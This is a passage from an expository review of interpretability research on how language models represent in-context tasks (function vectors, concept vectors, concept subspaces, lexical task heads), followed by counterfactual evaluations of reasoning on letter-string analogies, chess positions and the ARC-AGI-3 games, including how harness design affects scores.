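The experiment covered seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The open-ended prompts had five solved examples and required a word as the answer. The multiple-choice prompts had three solved examples, each with four options, and required a letter. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

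Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head in each model twice. The first ranking was by causal effect in activation patching, averaged over all three formats. The top heads in this ranking make up the function vector.

The second ranking used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, it works like this:

1. Record the head's output at the last position of every prompt.
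2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, which gives about 550,000 numbers.
3. Mark each pair with 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores highly if its outputs are most alike when the relation is the same. Here is a made-up case with four prompts and two heads:

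| Pair of prompts | Mark | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Plural open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

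Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible with these six marks. Head B responds mainly to the format and scores −0.21. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

In all four models, the five heads with the strongest effect on answers included none of the five with the most stable representations. The two properties could still be related, because two random sets of five heads would rarely overlap either. Longer lists do overlap. In the smallest Llama, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 heads for each property had 28 in common, when chance alone would give about 10. Some heads therefore seem to have both properties to a moderate degree.

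In the larger Llama, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different types of question. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, although they kept some trace of the format.

Function vectors still grouped by format when the team changed the multiple-choice prompts to ask for a word, so the grouping isn't just a result of the model producing a letter in one format and a word in the other. The team also tested whether extra heads needed only for multiple choice were hiding a shared representation. They looked at just the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, and those heads' outputs were still nearly at right angles across the two types of question.

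### What each vector does to "salty"

To see how these differences affect answers, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mixed two tasks. One prompt had three antonym pairs and two English-to-French translations, followed by the word "salty". Without intervention, the larger Llama gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word "sale", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to test whether it would make the antonym more likely. The table shows which token gained the most probability and its gain in percentage points.

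| Prompts the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The token "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and "dou", as in "doux", had the next largest gain. So the French function vector carried the idea of an opposite, but also the language. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer, which in those prompts begins with an opening bracket before the letter.

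The concept vectors favoured "sweet" every time. But when the formats matched, the function vector had the larger effect, as it usually did across other relations and models. Opiełka and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between strength and consistency.

The team also tested whether the concept vector stands only for "English antonym", which would equally explain the answer "sweet". They used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model favour Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector therefore carried the relation without fixing the language, as an abstract representation of "opposite" should.

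But in both experiments the prompt already contained examples of the relation, and without such examples concept vectors had almost no effect. They seem to strengthen a task the model has already detected, while function vectors can make the model start one.

### Function vectors that transfer

Other recent experiments make function vectors look more general. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built each translation vector from prompts that paired English words with their translations in only one language, either French, German or Spanish. They added each vector while a model processed an English word with no examples, then checked how highly the model ranked the correct translation in ten languages. The ranking improved in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For the word "password", Llama-3.2-3B became 21 percentage points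 more likely to produce the Spanish translation and slightly more likely to produce the Chinese, Japanese and Czech ones.

The vectors for different target languages also came from largely the same heads. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten highest-ranked heads were the same for every language pair. When the team removed a vector's direction from the residual stream, translation got worse in other languages too, while scores on standard reasoning and knowledge tests changed by at most one or two points.

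This is good evidence that translation into different languages relies on shared mechanisms. But as Laiyk and colleagues point out, the measure counts a word's move from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 as a large improvement, even though the model would still never say that word. The models were also small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The result is compatible with the "salty" experiment. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts. Both experiments suggest that a function vector can contain a general signal for "answer in a foreign language". The vector looks abstract when the task is translation, because that signal is part of the relation, but looks tied to its format when the task is antonyms, because the signal is left over from the prompts the vector came from.

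Nadaf's single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale, using 12 tasks, six models and eight phrasings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf took a vector from one phrasing and added it to another, for every possible pair. On the tasks where vectors worked best, accuracy was less than 10 percentage points lower than when the vector came from the same phrasing. In Gemma 2, a vector for plurals was at least 99% accurate even with a new phrasing.

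However, every phrasing contained a word or symbol that named the task, so the vector could have helped just by strengthening an instruction the model already had. Nadaf also built the vectors from differences in the whole residual stream, not from selected heads, and didn't use multiple choice.

### Why similarity and transfer can disagree

Nadaf also found that vectors pointing in similar directions hardly transferred better. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most about 1% more of the variation in transfer. This matters because the claim that function vectors are tied to their format rests partly on low cosine similarity.

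A simple case shows how two vectors can be nearly at right angles and still share a relation. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part,

$$v = 3f + r$$

where $f$ and $r$ have length 1 and all the different format and relation directions are at right angles to one another. Each vector then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10.

- Antonyms and plurals in the same format share only the format part, so their cosine similarity is 9/10, or 0.9.
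- Antonyms in two different formats share only the relation part, so their cosine similarity is 1/10, or 0.1.

These values are similar to those Opiełka and colleagues measured, even though the relation part here is identical in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues argue that an abstract concept stored as a consistent direction should show up in cosine similarity. In this example it would, but only as a rise from 0 to 0.1, which is easy to miss. Function vectors that are nearly at right angles could therefore still share a relation part, though the example doesn't prove that they do.

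The patching results give some evidence that part of the representation is shared across formats. When Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from one format into another in the larger Llama, mostly the same heads mattered as before, and none of the top concept-vector heads did. Copying the most effective head's output from French prompts into English ones raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 41 percentage points. The rise was 23 points from multiple-choice into open-ended English prompts, but only 2 points in the opposite direction. So the output of these heads helps in other formats, though not reliably.

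This seems to conflict with the "salty" experiment, where the multiple-choice function vector mainly produced a bracket. The results may differ because the researchers intervened differently. In patching, they replaced the output of one head at its normal strength, in a prompt whose examples already showed the right format. In steering, they added the outputs of five heads together and multiplied them by 10. In the simple case above, this would give a format part of 30 and a relation part of 10, and the format part could easily determine the output. Researchers could check this by subtracting the average function vector for each format and steering with what remains.

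### A concept subspace

Instead of adding up heads, a researcher can look for a few directions in the residual stream that carry the relation. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, started from linear regression. Suppose each task is a list of $d$ slopes, $w$, but tasks differ only in $r$ underlying ways:

$$w = U\beta$$

Here $U$ is a fixed table with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\beta$ holds the $r$ numbers that identify the task. If there are 1,000 slopes but only three underlying numbers, a learner that knows $U$ has to estimate only those three from the prompt. The possible tasks lie in a small subspace, much as the points on a tabletop lie in one plane of a room.

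If language models represent relations in this way, a small subspace of the residual stream should be enough to restore a task. The team tested this in Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations, such as a country and its capital:

1. They gave the model prompts with 12 examples and recorded the residual stream at the last position in layer 30 of 32.
2. They looked for directions in which these activations varied together with the vector that the model uses to score the correct answer. Between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough to meet their 98% threshold.
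3. They ran prompts with disrupted examples and patched in only the part of the intact activation that lay in this subspace.

If $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{intact}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Accuracy was 40.0% without the patch and 66.0% with intact prompts. Patching the subspace raised it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the subspace part with one from a different relation, and the model switched to that relation 58.8% of the time. When they used a random subspace of the same size, the model switched only 2.3% of the time.

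Prompts with the same relation also clustered together in the subspace. The team wrote five relations as symbols, as questions and answers, and as ordinary prose. They measured the clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the subspace, the score was 0.411 for relations and −0.007 for formats. In the remaining dimensions, it was 0.022 for relations and 0.173 for formats.

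This representation may partly encode answers, although it appears both abstract and causal. The researchers chose the subspace because it varied with the correct answer, and patched it two layers before the end, using an intact prompt with the same query. A patch that carried "Paris" would restore the correct answer even if it contained nothing about capitals in general. The switch to another relation has the same weakness, because the patch came from a prompt about the same entity and could have carried the new answer. Todd and colleagues' function vectors are averages over many prompts and stop working in late layers, so a stored answer is a much less likely explanation for their effect.

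The grouping could also come from similarity among the answers, since capitals resemble one another more than they resemble languages, however the prompt is worded. Multiple choice would be a better test, because the answers to every relation would be the same few letters, but Tang and colleagues didn't include it. Representations were also similar across their formats before they isolated the subspace, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 in the whole residual stream.

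The dimensions outside the subspace were sometimes useful too. When the team added activations from intact prompts to a run without examples, the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy when the intact prompts had one example and 58% when they had 12. The part inside the subspace gave 51% and about 66%.

### Heads whose outputs describe the task

The best candidate so far for a shared, causal representation comes from attention heads whose outputs people can read. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which converts a head's output directly into vocabulary tokens. Some outputs corresponded to words that describe the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "opposite" on antonym prompts. Another gave "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about who makes a product.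 The team named these heads lexical task heads.

The researchers compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average across tasks, 73% of the lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. To test whether the heads' outputs also served the same function, the researchers averaged the outputs over many prompts of one kind and patched the average into a prompt that contained only the query word. Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs of the same heads on a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect.

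The heads can explain some of the differences in accuracy between prompts. The model's accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt's wording. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the lexical task heads more strongly, and strengthening those heads corrected some of the failures. In one case, the examples included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where North Korea could be either the missile's maker or its country. The model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, when the intended answer was its maker, Dodge. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries.

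The shared representation is only part of the mechanism. Patching these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The criterion for selecting heads was also lenient, since a head qualified if its top ten tokens included a word from the researchers' list on at least 10% of prompts. In both kinds of prompt the answer is a word, so the experiment doesn't test the change of format on which function vectors performed worst.

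Yang and colleagues consider lexical task heads distinct from function-vector heads. Earlier research found that function-vector heads differ depending on whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. Nadaf's results fit this distinction. His vectors often steered a model with more than 90% accuracy, but the logit lens decoded them into an incoherent mixture of words. A model may therefore have several representations of one task that differ in how far they generalise and in whether people can read them.

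### How examples combine

Function vectors may absorb the format because of how a model assembles them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last position in a prompt could see only the query and one example. This gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. They then tried to rebuild the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

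$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

All prompts in a batch shared the same weights $w_i$, so the weights depended on an example's position, not its content. In Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and reproduced most of their effect on answers.

If each example contributes something like "antonym, in French", then adding up five of them strengthens both the antonym relation and the French. The words differ between examples and partly cancel out, but the language and layout don't, because they are the same in every example. This would explain why function vectors generalise well to new words but badly to new formats. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could mix formats within a prompt and check whether the resulting vector depends less on any one format.

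The model gives more weight to informative examples in this sum. The pair "walk → walked" clearly shows the past tense, while "cut → cut" could also show a word copied unchanged. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention that function-vector heads gave to the examples. When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, that share fell to 32%. The model had apparently used some examples to determine how informative others were.

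### Negation and hidden rules

Most of these experiments use relations between single words. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied a relation that depends on sentence structure. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". Another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. Function vectors worked well for finding the negating word, restoring up to 90% of the answers that GPT-J got right with ten examples and 80% for Qwen3-4B. For scope, they restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and format.

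Even with ten examples, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on scope depended heavily on the answer format. It scored 76.0% when it copied out the affected words, 69.8% when it put them in brackets, 32.6% when it gave only the last one, and 0% when it marked each token with a 0 or 1. A model with a single, usable representation of scope should find it easier to give the last word than the whole phrase. The 0% is less informative, because writing a long string of digits is itself hard.

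Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models a task with hidden rules. Each participant responded "left" or "right" to four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "zir", and learned after each response whether it had earned a reward. From time to time, all four correct responses reversed without warning. A participant who has grasped that there are two opposite sets of rules can switch all four responses after one mistake, while one who has learned four separate associations has to relearn each of them.

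In some sessions, the models switched after one mistake. Their accuracy on the next word was about 80%, compared with more than 90% for people. Both figures are inflated because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by their accuracy on that word. Models switched this way in a smaller share of sessions than people did, though the models' share rose with their size.

To find out whether a model represented the current set of rules abstractly, the researchers trained a simple decoder to recognise it in some conditions and tested it in others. For example, a decoder could learn from trials with a $25 reward and then face trials with a $5 reward. They also measured whether switching rules moved the activations in the same direction under different conditions. If $h_{1,a}$ is the average activation under the first set of rules in condition $a$, this means comparing

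$$h_{2,a} - h_{1,a} \quad\text{with}\quad h_{2,b} - h_{1,b}$$

When the two differences are parallel, the model represents the rule change the same way in both conditions. Zeng and Wang call this abstract geometry. They found more of it, mainly in the middle and higher layers, in sessions where models switched at once.

They then trained the higher layers to have more of this geometric structure, and quick switching became 2.7 times as common. This is causal evidence of a sort, but it is weaker than evidence from patching about what a model already does, because the extra training may have created a new mechanism instead of strengthening an existing one.

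### What would show that a representation is both abstract and causal

A convincing experiment would need to combine tests that researchers have so far mostly run separately:

1. **Choose and test on different material.** The researchers would pick out the representation using some relations and formats and test it on others, so that the method of selection can't guarantee the result.
2. **Change the form of the answer.** They would take the representation from open-ended antonym prompts and insert it into a multiple-choice question about a different word. The model should answer with the letter of the correct option, which the inserted representation could not have contained.
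3. **Give no other clue to the relation.** Otherwise the representation might only strengthen a task that the model has already detected.
4. **Remove it.** Antonym questions should then get harder in every format, while other relations stay largely intact.

Concept vectors pass part of the second test, since English ones produced Spanish antonyms, but they fail the third, whereas function vectors pass the third and often fail the second. Lexical task heads do well on the third test across instructions and examples, and translation vectors do well on the fourth across languages, but neither has been tested on multiple choice. In Wessel's experiments, heads from the ABA circuit transferred a rule between prompts that shared no tokens, so they could not have been copying the answer, but all the prompts had the same layout.

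The fourth test would also help explain what the concept-vector heads do. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or that they might belong to a backup circuit that normally has little influence. If they detect the relation, disabling them should weaken the function vectors and lower accuracy. If they are a backup, disabling them alone should change little, but disabling both groups should lower accuracy more than disabling only the function-vector heads.

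## Does performance survive when a familiar task is changed?

Most companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers can't disable attention heads in them and have to study the models' answers instead. Counterfactual tests make those answers more informative by keeping the logic of a familiar task but changing a convention that almost all training text follows. Flipped labels, where bad reviews are labeled "positive", are a simple example.

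Addition in base nine can also test whether a model has learned a general method. The school method still works, but we carry at nine instead of ten, so 6 + 5 gives 12 (one nine and two ones). A model that had learned the method would only need to change when it carries, while one that had memorised that 6 + 5 ends in 1 would get the last digit wrong.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) treats a task as a function $f_w$ from inputs to answers, where $w$ stands for the conventions that the task assumes. A counterfactual test keeps $f$ and changes $w$, and the result of interest is the drop in accuracy:

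$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}\big(f_{w_{\text{default}}}\big) - \text{accuracy}\big(f_{w_{\text{changed}}}\big)$$

A model that has learned the general procedure should show little or no drop in performance, as long as it understands the new convention and the altered task is no harder in itself. Researchers can check the difficulty by giving both versions to people.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on altered versions of 11 familiar tasks, and accuracy consistently fell. But on most tasks, the models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the reasoning transfers, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. This pattern could also arise because models that follow instructions better will do better on both versions. The correlation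 didn't hold on spatial reasoning, where GPT-4 had the highest accuracy under the usual conventions and the largest drop, while PaLM-2 started lower and had the smallest drop.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The longest dispute over such tests concerns letter-string analogies, a type of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. Here is an ordinary one:

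```
a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?
```

Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. The altered version comes with a new alphabet:

```
First nine letters:  x y l k w b f z t
Next nine letters:   n j r q a h v g m
Last eight letters:  u o p d i c s e

q a h v → q a h g
k w b f → ?
```

1. In this alphabet, "g" comes straight after "v", so the rule is the same as before.
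2. The last letter of the second string is "f", and the letter after it is "z".
3. The answer is "k w b z". A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer "k w b g".

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. They called the test zero-shot because GPT-3 saw no other solved puzzles, although the first line of each puzzle serves as one example.

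Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating its training data. GPT-3 did worse when they introduced a shuffled alphabet and puzzles with a gap of two letters instead of one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison using 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with altered ones and worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, which combined several complications such as reversing the string and doubling its letters, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%. Those scores were too low for a changed alphabet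 to reduce them much, so only the simple problems test robustness well.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, three-by-three grids in which the solver fills in a missing entry. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had always put the gap in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| | Original grids | Gap moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
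|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models handled new symbols easily, although this variant left out grids with rising or falling numbers because the symbols have no order. Moving the gap away from the last corner lowered their scores by about 33 percentage points. So what they had learned worked for new content but not for a new layout, much as function vectors do. The scores probably fell because a model can fill a gap in the last corner by continuing the text, which is what it was trained to do.

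### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. The solver has to count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. If counting was the obstacle, a model with a reliable way to count should succeed.

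They therefore tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In one problem, which used a reordered alphabet, "q a h v" changed to "q a h m". GPT-4's code converted these strings to their positions in that alphabet: 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 then applied the same two-place shift to the last letter of "k w b f", which gave the correct answer, "k w b t". Across 120 problems, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 people, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. The result was nearly the same with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 had not just memorised the published puzzles.

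Even with code, the error counts that Webb and colleagues list add up to 50 wrong answers out of 120, with 20 of 60 for a gap of one letter and 30 of 60 for a gap of two. They point out that 23 of these errors followed a different rule that also fits the example. For instance, "x k l y w → x y l k w" puts the letters in order, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. The swapping rule turns "h r q a j" into "h a q r j", while the sorting rule turns it into "j r q a h", the answer they counted as correct. People made errors of this type at a similar rate in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

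Some of the improvement with code may have come from step-by-step reasoning rather than the ability to count. GPT-4 usually reasoned step by step first when it had code, but it was told to give only the answer when it didn't. Letting GPT-4 reason at length without code would have separated the two effects.

Counting is also a weak explanation for failures on the easiest altered problems. The alphabet is in the prompt, so to find the letter after "f", a model only has to locate "f" in the list and copy what follows, as an induction head does. When Lewis and Mitchell asked their models directly for the next or previous letter in the new alphabets, accuracy was generally high. The models could apparently do this step alone but often failed when they also had to infer the rule and override the usual alphabet. Counting is a more plausible explanation for failures on problems with a gap of two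 letters.

None of this evidence comes from current models. The model versions in the dispute date from 2022 to early 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess lets researchers test newer models on positions that range from very common to practically impossible. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made 500 positions of each of three kinds:

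- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players, so training text has probably covered them thoroughly.
- Nearby positions result from ten random legal moves by each side and don't appear in the database. They still resemble the early part of a game.
- Random positions have two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. Most would never arise in a real game.

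The model received each position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then evaluated the position before and after the move. The loss, in hundredths of a pawn, is

$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\; e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\big)$$

where $e$ is Stockfish's evaluation from the point of view of the player who moves. A loss below 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000. The table shows the results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

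| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Nearby | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Random | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost 26 on average with minimal reasoning, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. In random positions, its legal moves were no better than moves picked at random.

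Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who knows how a knight moves should know it on any board. This is a good argument, but the number of illegal moves also depends on which rules the positions test. In one of their random positions, White's king is in check, which rules out most moves. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, tried to capture with a knight, but neither move would have ended the check. A king is seldom in check in a standard opening, so random positions may test this rule more often.

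Part of Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves comes from the format of its answers. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude reasoned in prose, against instructions, and hit a length limit. Pleiss and colleagues counted these truncated answers as illegal unless they contained a legal move. Without the truncated answers, the rate falls to 54%, still far above 2.2%.

The three kinds of position also differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program trained only by playing itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 depending on the kind of position. Random positions are unfamiliar to Leela too, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues had no human results for comparison, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate novelty from difficulty. They also didn't test whether the models would do better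 if the board were written differently.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning to a moderate level cut its average loss from about 51 to 12 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two losses rose from about 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly improves the retrieval of what a model already knows. But the difference between the losses shrank from about eight pawns to three. The ratio rose because the loss in familiar positions fell by a larger share, even though play improved in both kinds of position. The results show that a large gap remained with reasoning, but not that reasoning works by retrieval.

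### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to use puzzles that have no familiar version. Chollet designed the original to measure learning efficiency, not skill. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version. In the second, each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

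ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and no statement of the goal, so it has to find out by acting what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the score is

$$s = \min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

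At launch, the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. ARC-AGI-3 percentages are therefore not shares of games won, and they are not comparable with scores on the earlier versions.

The next table gives the scores under two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the model developer's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

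| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The March figure is the best score at launch, which the ARC Prize Foundation recalculated in April. In the first version of the foundation's paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. The December figures come from a news article, Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain than the scores ARC Prize published itself.

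Scores jumped from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol about three months later, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### Failures of memory and perception

A player can know the rules of a game and still lose by forgetting them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to this kind of forgetting. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to reconstruct its plans from what remained. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old context raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test itself and may have used different games from the official test.

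Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built with knowledge of the benchmark is not (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a cleaner comparison, because they use the same model in the standard harness and with OpenAI's context management. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 96.7% with OpenAI's context management, even when its reasoning effort is set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scores with maximum effort in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An inability to work out the games therefore doesn't explain most of the points Astra lost in the standard harness.

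Memory errors can greatly lower a model's score on a game it understands. Suppose a model has worked out a game that takes 20 moves, but it has to recall the rules correctly at every move and has a 90% chance of doing so each time. It will complete $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its attempts. If a better harness raises that chance to 99%, the model will complete 82% with the same understanding of the game.

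Memory doesn't explain every low score. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The model could evidently read the screen and use the controls when people supplied a strategy, but that strategy didn't help with the unfamiliar game. Part of its difficulty was probably working out what to do. A failure of perception is a more plausible explanation in chess, because the models had to reconstruct the whole board from one line of symbols before they could consider a move.

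### Successes that come from practice

ARC Prize doesn't publish its main test games, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. But its developer can still make or buy many similar games for training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and considers practice on similar puzzles a plausible reason for the model's lead. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual test games.

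Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, partly tests whether performance survives when a familiar task is changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of puzzle, although he can't determine from the benchmark what data Anthropic used.

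With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Working out an unfamiliar game from so few actions is a strong example of in-context learning. But the action count covers only experience gained inside the game, while Chollet's idea of efficiency also accounts for earlier practice. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games will also test the controls quickly and guess the goal early.

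Training on many puzzle games could still teach a model general ways to explore and test hypotheses, just as training on one type of sum of waves made Zhang and colleagues' network much better at most other types. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the ARC Prize games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A better test of breadth would use games with open-ended goals, or with combinations of rules that the model hasn't practiced, though only the developer can be sure which combinations those are.

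Astra's notes partly show how it plays. It recorded the state of a game in its own compact notation, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In the standard harness, these notes are what it carries from one move to the next, so it must depend on them to some extent. But they contain its conclusions, not the computation that led to them, and the two can differ, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition.

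## Do language models acquire skills one at a time and keep them?

Scores on chess positions and puzzle games measure what a finished model can do. To see how it developed those abilities, researchers test its checkpoints, the copies that some developers save and publish during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

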